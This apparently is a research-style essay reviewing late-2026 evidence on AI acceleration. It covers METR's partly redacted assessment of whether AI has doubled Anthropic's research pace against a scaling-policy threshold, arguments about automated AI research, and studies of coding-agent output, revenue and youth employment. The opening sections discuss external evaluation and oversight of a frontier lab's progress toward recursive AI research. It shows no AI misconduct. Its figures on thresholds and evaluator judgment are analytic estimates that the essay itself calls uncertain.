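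Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reasons for redacting without endorsing them, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

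METR published the AECI trend, so outsiders can redraw it and question its assumptions, as dprkay did. But METR left out its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check either one.

That word deserves some weight. METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, so it did not accept the company's claims by habit. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and their conclusion is more convincing because they changed their minds after seeing private data. However, METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The missing pages therefore probably don't contain decisive proof.

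Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena the company. A second evaluator with the same access would also help, because nobody outside METR can tell whether another team would have reached 1.3 or 3 from the same records.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In early November, days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. This statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because companies have to be careful about what they tell investors. But companies also use such filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, and the word "may" commits Anthropic to little.

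Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. The company's estimates had been close to that threshold for months.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2 |
| August | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
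| Early November | Anthropic's securities filing | May imminently meet the threshold of 2 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

These statements can be reconciled, because an estimate of about 2 that could easily be 1.3 or 3 is too uncertain to establish whether the true value is above or below 2. The second condition is also vague. If the policy requires only that AI be a plausible main cause, METR's 80% satisfies it. If AI alone must double the pace and accounts for 80% of the increase, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before.

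### Whether the pace will keep rising

Even if we knew that AI had doubled the pace of research, we would not know whether the pace would double again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps and asks what METR's findings imply about each.

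In the first step, better models do more research work. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. In the second step, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort, which a shortage of chips could prevent. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that such a shortage would stop AI labour from helping much at all. A shortage could still begin to matter later, which Davidson always considered more likely. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which will still need more chips.

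The last step is turning research effort into better models. Davidson thinks new training methods such as reinforcement learning also contributed to the faster pace by making progress easier for a while. The acceleration must have some cause, so anyone who doubts that it was AI should raise their estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces.

Davidson's conclusion about chips depends on the same missing number as Tadepalli's argument. Davidson assumes that growth in computing power has not sped up, and so treats the doubling as evidence of what extra labour can do on its own. If Anthropic moved many more chips to experiments, the doubling does not isolate the effect of labour and is much weaker evidence of how far AI labour can make up for scarce chips. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to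 sustain further acceleration.

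## Software shipped, adoption and revenue

Most software comes from companies that buy AI tools rather than build them, so if those tools had made software development several times faster, the effects should be visible outside the AI laboratories. Engineering teams of the same size would finish several times as many features and fixes, people would have more software they wanted to use, and customers would pay AI companies a good part of what they gained.

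### More code, slightly more finished work

In October 2026 Ars Technica reported that coding agents produce more code but not more software, and Slashdot repeated the headline in *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The report covered *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper's August version used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows companies what their engineers are doing. They cover code changes, calendar entries and tasks tracked in Jira.

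Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. If adopters went from 100 finished tasks a month to 110 while the others went from 100 to 104, agents would get credit for 6 of the 10 extra tasks. The comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without agents. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible, because legal approval, security checks and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to growth.

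After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use. The rise in resolved issues was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The issues don't seem to have become bigger, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

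The headline overstated the study's result, which ruled out a gain above 12% but not a gain of 10%. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff's blog post about the revision, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), reports new estimates of 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues. The increase in resolved issues is only borderline significant, but it is above the August version's upper bound. The sample of firms also changed, so better agents may not explain the whole difference.

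Both versions average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use agents. If only half the engineers used agents, a gain of 13.7% for the firm would mean a gain of about 27% for those users. Agents would then be valuable tools, but a firm whose software work had become three times as fast would have finished 200% more work.

### Where the extra code goes

The extra code waits for people to review it. According to Woodruff, pull requests took 56% longer to get approved, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each one. Because 36% more pull requests also arrived, a firm has roughly 2.1 times as many awaiting approval at any moment (1.36 × 1.56).

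Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If engineers did only these two tasks and their total hours stayed the same, review would have grown from about a third of their work to nearly half.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much in the short run, because in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and new employees would have to learn it first. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

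The slower reviews may be helping to keep bugs out. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, although Chen and Stratton's model implies that the submitted code got worse. Woodruff had argued that most teams approve AI's code without reading it properly, but he withdrew the claim a few days later, after seeing these results. He still thinks firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and notes that counting bug reports can miss serious outages.

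Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its present speed, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341%. Even that is only about 35% a year, so neither case looks like a transformation within months. The gap between the two cases shows how much may depend on whether AI can review the code that people now have to read.

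In June 2026 Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, named verification and security as bottlenecks at Anthropic, in addition to review, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

### From lines of code to releases

A second large study followed individual developers instead of firms. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. By 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, showed these combined gains:

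| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would inflate all of these numbers. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by running the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer, so the timing of adoption can explain only part of the gain.

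Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. In the version that best fits their data on autocomplete, making one stage's output *g* times as large makes the next stage's output

[0.75 × *g*^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as large. The 0.25 inside the brackets is the weight of human effort, and the exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human attention. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.3 times the old level. The formula turns that into 1.5 times as many files and, after four more stages, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figures were 1.5 and 1.10.

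If *g* grows without limit, so that code is infinite and free, the formula still gives only 59% more files and about 9% more releases, which autocomplete had already achieved. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim it describes real software production exactly. But it fits well enough to show why even a huge further increase in code might change little by itself.

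Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many features into each one without releasing more often. The study also leaves out the private software that companies write for their own use. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developer chose each tool.

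### New apps that few people use

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. In Google's store, the number rose from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month after a long decline. New Chrome extensions increased from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

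People did not use more new software as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat or fell in all three stores for which they had data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps fail to reach users, which may be slightly too harsh. If 86% of new apps still failed to find even a small audience when Apple's store was gaining 100,000 apps a month, 14,000 a month did find one. Before the boom, 21% of at most 50,000 new apps a month did, which is at most 10,500. So the number of new apps with some users may have grown by a third or more, even though total use did not. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users have trouble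 finding them.

### Record activity on GitHub

The most widely quoted figures measure activity. GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on the platform, on 28 October. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives the main figures. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. Developers and agents made 34.3 billion commits in the year to September, up from 12.9 billion the year before.

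GitHub can detect only some agents, so their true share of pull requests is higher. Detected agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. They therefore opened roughly 18 million in March, which was 17% of the total, so about 90 million pull requests that month had no detected agent. By September, that number had grown to as many as 165 million. People did not suddenly start writing almost twice as much code by hand, so undetected agents or other automated programs probably produced much of the increase.

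A share of pull requests is also different from a share of commits. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of public commits in early 2026. Their count excludes any Claude Code work that developers commit under their own names.

GitHub's own figures, like those in the studies, show less growth at stages closer to finished software. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits grew sixfold in a year but merged pull requests only fourfold. Even a merged pull request may be a one-word correction, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that none of these totals measures whether the software is good or useful.

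| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of GitHub pull requests | From 17% to over 40% in six months | Activity |
| Commits on GitHub | 2.7 times in a year | Activity |
| Merged pull requests on GitHub | 3.2 times in two years | Accepted changes of any size |
| Releases, from Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times with all AI tools | Finished versions |
| Resolved issues, from Chen and Stratton | 1.14 times after a firm adopts agents | Finished tasks |
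| New apps in Apple's store | At least doubled by April 2026 | Finished products, used or not |
| Use of new apps | Flat or falling | Software that people want |

### Delivery speed and failures

CircleCI automatically builds and tests its customers' code. Its early-2026 report covered 28 million runs and found that average activity had risen by 59% in a year, with most of the gain in the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. The average therefore describes very few teams. If all teams had started level and only the top 5% had improved, those teams would have had to become almost 13 times as active to raise the average that much.

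By August some of the problems had eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the pass rate for tests on main branches had risen from a five-year low and that teams were repairing broken code sooner. Activity on feature branches was 40% higher than in the first quarter, but most teams were still not delivering faster. They had started more work than they could finish, much like the firms in Chen and Stratton's data.

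Evidence on failures is mixed. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in its *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) that teams using AI delivered more but had less stable systems. DX's *state of ai impact in engineering q2 report*, from a company that sells productivity measurement, describes growing swings in the share of changes that cause a failure. At many companies this share rose or fell by up to 3 percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Engineers found code easier to maintain but had less confidence in their changes.

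Individual companies can increase their code output much more than Chen and Stratton's average firm. Spotify, a large established company, more than doubled its monthly merged changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and then had to review its controls on quality and reliability. The amount of useful software it produced probably grew by less than its merged changes did.

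### Who uses AI, and why surveys disagree

Software companies have adopted AI faster than most. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reports that 16% of employees surveyed used AI at work every day and 53% used it at least a few times a year. People can use the same survey to argue that AI is everywhere or that it isn't, depending on which figure they quote.

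A share of firms can also be very different from a share of workers. For example, an economy might have 90 small firms with 10 employees each and 10 large ones with 1,000 each. If 17 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, a quarter of firms use it, but those firms employ three quarters of the workers. If one in five of those workers used AI daily, daily users would make up 15% of the workforce. So the Census Bureau's quarter and Gallup's 16% could both be right.

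How a survey question describes AI use matters as much as the unit it counts. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements counts as a user if the question covers AI anywhere in the business, but not if it covers only making goods or providing services. Comparisons over time are therefore safe only if the question has stayed the same. People may also not know that a program they use every day contains AI, and a manager may not know that staff are using their own AI accounts.

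McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Any effect counts, so a company that saved a little on translation is counted the same as one that rebuilt its whole business around AI. The share could therefore stay flat while the effect grew at the companies already included. But if AI had made most office work several times faster, many more than 37% of companies should have noticed an effect on their profits.

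### What revenue shows

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of commits, because customers have to pay and a company can be prosecuted for misstating its sales in a securities filing. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its 2 November filing, according to Fortune, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144% from the first to the second. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

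OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue projected over a full year, was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of November it was about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. It had barely changed in the previous two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales differently. In September many outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's accounts do. If a cloud company sells $100 of AI and keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 and OpenAI's records $80. Comparing Anthropic's $17 billion directly with OpenAI's figures therefore overstates Anthropic's lead.

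Some of Anthropic's growth also came from winning customers who might otherwise have paid a rival. OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The two companies' combined revenue grew about five and a half times, which is a better indicator of demand for AI than Anthropic's twelvefold growth. Coding accounts for a large part of that demand. Rojas puts companies' spending on AI coding tools at over $34 billion in 2026, most of it going to two suppliers.

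Usage can grow while revenue stays flat if prices fall. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, it falls by about a third in two months, so customers whose spending stayed flat could have bought about 50% more work of the same quality. Many will have moved to newer, more expensive models instead, so OpenAI's flat revenue doesn't show whether they got more done.

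The main limitation of revenue as evidence is that customers will pay for a modest gain. If an engineer costs a company $15,000 a month and agents for that engineer cost another $1,000, a 7% productivity improvement covers the expense. Some companies will also pay for a year or two to find out whether agents help, or because they fear falling behind. Fast-growing revenue is therefore strong evidence that buyers find AI useful or expect to, and against the view that coding agents are mostly hype. But revenue would look much the same whether agents made engineers 15% or 150% more productive, so it barely helps distinguish between those possibilities.

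### Slow diffusion or missing ability?

People who expect a transformation can answer that useful technologies always take years to spread. Demirer and colleagues cite Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies have to approve a tool, train people and reorganise their work around it. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) describes a DORA finding that productivity dips for one to three months after adoption before output climbs. Amodei also expects revenue to lag behind the technology.

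Studies by Chen and Stratton and by Demirer and colleagues measured firms and developers after they had adopted agents. These adopters produced much more code but only a little more finished software. Slow adoption can't explain that small increase, though it does explain why AI has had little effect on companies that don't use it.

A better version of the argument is that adopters haven't yet learned to use agents well, in which case their gains should rise with experience. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who began using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off under two successive models. It rose sharply only when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that model quality was the limit, at least for writing code. Companies may take longer to reorganise their review processes, and releases did increase gradually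 in the months after adoption.

Sceptics think the expected output is missing because AI can't yet produce it, and they are at least half right. People still review most of the code because they don't trust AI to do it alone, and they still decide what users need. If agents could do both reliably, firms would have little reason to let a queue of finished code grow while it awaits human review. But regulation, habit and legal responsibility would keep some people in the process even if agents were as good as people at the work, so output isn't an exact measure of ability.

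If review is the main bottleneck and models get good enough to do it, the gain could come quickly, because firms already have the code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that researchers expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton's estimate for finished work rose between August and November, a small sign that this has begun. If the delay comes mostly from institutions, better models will help less.

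These figures don't rule out a much larger speed-up inside an AI laboratory. A researcher can write a program, use it for one experiment and throw it away, without having to maintain or sell it. Such code needs less review than a bank's payment system, and faster coding leads more directly to results. The weak figures for finished software are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI has already made the software industry several times as productive, but only weak evidence against METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up.

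## Jobs and productivity

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, software developers should be among the first to lose their jobs, because AI has improved at coding sooner than at most other office work. Developers' job prospects are worse than in 2022, but much of the decline came before AI agents could do much.

US employment statistics distinguish between programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code, and software developers, who also design the software. In the government's household survey, the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter in the two years to early 2025. The number of developers, who outnumber programmers by more than ten to one, hardly changed.

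Software job postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their early-2020 level by mid-2025. Most of that fall had happened by the end of 2023, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that Indeed's postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents are destroying demand for engineers.

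By July 2025, employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes employment of older workers in the same kinds of job as stable or growing.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The figure for young developers comes from an early version of the most influential study in this debate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

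To find out whether AI matters, the researchers measure how exposed each occupation is to it. Their main measure divides an occupation into tasks and uses GPT-4 to rate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, therefore scores 0.5. The researchers rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups. The score describes what AI might do, not whether any employer uses it, and it predates AI agents.

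Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now employ 81% as many young people (0.89/1.10) as they would if they had kept pace with the others, which is the 19% gap in the headlines. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of an accountant widens the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed jobs and raising it in the others.

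Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would have reduced employment at these firms by only about 1%.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that agents are the cause. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it had grown by an average of 5.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. It grew by 4 points over the next eleven months, a rate of 4.4 points a year, so it widened no faster even though agents improved greatly. The gap also barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so the fall in hiring of young programmers doesn't explain it.

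A second measure of exposure fits the AI explanation better. Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mostly work with the model, and there employment among workers over 40 rose slightly. This pattern is harder to explain by a general slump in office work, though the usage data come from one company's customers.

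### Could something else explain the gap?

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because other changes that could reduce hiring happened around the time of its release. The US central bank had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. A 2022 change in US tax rules also made software development more expensive, because firms could no longer deduct its full cost at once. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the Stanford study was flawed in blaming AI, and pointed to interest rates as a possible cause.

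Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations made comparable in | Difference by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
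| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates make almost no difference. AI-exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to them than jobs such as construction, but the measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Offshoring is a more serious rival explanation, because a job that someone can do from home in Ohio can often be done for less from Poland or India. But among jobs that have to be done on site, those exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, also lost young workers relative to less exposed ones, which offshoring alone would not explain. The question is not settled, because the economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles instead of payroll records and found that remote work explained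 much of the apparent effect of AI.

Controlling for education halves the estimate. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI.

The pandemic boom explains only some of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. It returned to its old level at about the time ChatGPT came out. If firms were only undoing the boom, the decline should have stopped there.

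I worry more about the sample. ADP's customers are larger than typical firms and have more jobs exposed to AI. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was −13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but −2.2 points in a large national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The national effect on young workers could therefore be much smaller than the published estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive facts and say they do not estimate what AI caused.

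### Missing office jobs in the United States

A second American study compares white-collar employment with its earlier trend, rather than comparing occupations with each other. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the study, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining for the AI economy. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

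Unlike the 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million depends on the trend line. The shortfall is 4.5% after nearly seven years, so it would disappear if the underlying growth of office work had slowed, for any reason, by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

Their figures on entry-level work are closer to a test of AI's effect, because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of vacancies open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it was almost unchanged. The drop in those industries is small. If 20% of an industry's vacancies were normally entry-level, the share would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%.

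### France and Canada

In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks than in other occupations, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank, the Banque de France. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

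But contracts also ended less often, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. So far, therefore, AI has affected who gets hired without visibly reducing the number of people employed.

In Canada the evidence for any AI effect is weaker. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, as would be expected if AI were having an effect. However, Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was also weaker for people without a degree, who tend to have less exposed jobs. Mehdi and Frenette mention trade tensions with the United States and rapid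 demographic change as other possible causes.

A later Statistics Canada study again found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Researchers at the Bank of Canada reached a more worrying result, according to The Logic. They compared how easily people in the most and least exposed occupations found work. The gap widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, but there was almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs. The two Canadian institutions measured different things, and employment can hold steady while jobseekers struggle if people who already have jobs stay in them.

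Employers' answers don't suggest mass replacement either. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on jobs. A euro-area survey described by the Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth. That may be because firms that are doing well have more money to spend on AI.

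### Why hiring falls before anyone is laid off

In the US payroll data, the gap for young workers comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to lose or leave them. The French and Canadian findings are similar, and employers have good reasons to behave this way.

A manager can leave a post empty at little cost and fill it later if they turn out to be wrong about AI, whereas layoffs cost money, damage morale and, in countries such as France, involve legal obligations. At an April 2026 hearing, the French parliament heard a version of this argument, that firms limit hiring first while a technology is immature (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 62*, 2026). Beginners suffer most because they depend on new vacancies, while experienced workers can stay in their jobs.

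Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff and 20% of them leave or are promoted each year. If it hires 10 replacements a year instead of the usual 20, it will have 90 juniors after one year and 82 after two. Layoff figures would not show this decline, because the firm dismissed no one.

By the same arithmetic, if the firm stopped hiring altogether, it would still have 51 of the 100 after three years. Replacing jobs "within months" would therefore require large numbers of layoffs, and the payroll data to June 2026 show no sign of them. Reduced hiring could be an early stage of replacement, but hiring would also fall if firms were waiting to see what AI could do.

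### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, became one of the most enthusiastic advocates of running a company with fewer people.

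In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many reports treated this as the end of its experiment with AI customer service.

Klarna's headcount fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024 and 2,907 by November 2025, which does not show a reversal. Its revenue roughly doubled over the same period. In November 2025, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 customer service agents. The company kept the assistant but added some people to help customers whom the assistant served badly.

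The headcount also doesn't show that a chatbot replaced 2,600 employees. Most of Klarna's customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the headcount never included them. Siemiatkowski said in late 2024 that the company had stopped hiring about a year before and that about a fifth of its staff left every year. At that rate, a company that replaced nobody would go from 5,527 employees to about 3,540 in two years, close to Klarna's actual figure. Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when investors were turning against unprofitable technology companies.

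AI probably made Klarna's hiring freeze easier to sustain, because a company can't normally double its revenue with half the staff. But Klarna was also preparing to go public, so it had a strong incentive to present cost-cutting as a technological achievement.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

That motive makes employers' explanations for layoffs hard to interpret. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1.2 million announced US job cuts in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. American employers lay off or discharge about 20 million people in an ordinary year, so the cuts attributed to AI equal roughly 0.3% of that number.

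In February 2026 Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, said it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000 because AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. This was one of the clearest cases of a large company giving AI as the main reason for job cuts. But Block had only about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, so even after the cuts it would have over 50% more staff than before the pandemic. AI and earlier overhiring could both explain the cuts, since a company with too many employees may use AI as the occasion to reduce their number.

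DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but that employers sometimes blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. Employers have a motive to do this, because investors prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about weak sales or a hiring mistake.

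Companies can have an incentive to understate AI's role in layoffs when they report to the state. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had said yes. Corporate announcements may exaggerate AI's role and official forms may understate it, so neither gives a reliable count of layoffs caused by AI.

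### What faster software could add to national productivity

Productivity statistics avoid the question of motive because they measure output per hour worked, but they are noisy. US productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has averaged about 2% since.

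A large speed-up in software alone would barely change these figures. The US has about 1.9 million software developers and testers. They cost roughly $190,000 each per year, including benefits, or about $360 billion in total. That is 1.6% of the business-sector output that the statistics cover.

If demand for software is fixed, doubling developers' speed frees half of them for other work, which is worth about 0.8% of output. The gain is larger if cheaper software leads companies to build more of it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where spending on software work stays the same share of output, making developers *s* times as productive raises the economy's productivity by a factor of *s*^0.016.

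| Developers' productivity | Total gain if the amount of software is fixed | Total gain if companies build more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 times | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 times | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 times | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 10 times | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The first row uses Chen and Stratton's estimate of the increase in finished work after a firm adopts agents. The gains are one-off, not annual. Spread over three years, even a doubling would add only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year, too little to detect among the quarterly swings. Many engineers, scientists and analysts also write code, so the true share may be twice as large, which would roughly double the gains.

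National productivity growth is therefore poor evidence for or against a software boom. For software alone to add 2 percentage points a year to it, developers would have to become about 3.4 times as productive every year. A sustained rise of that size would almost certainly mean that AI was also speeding up a lot of work outside software.
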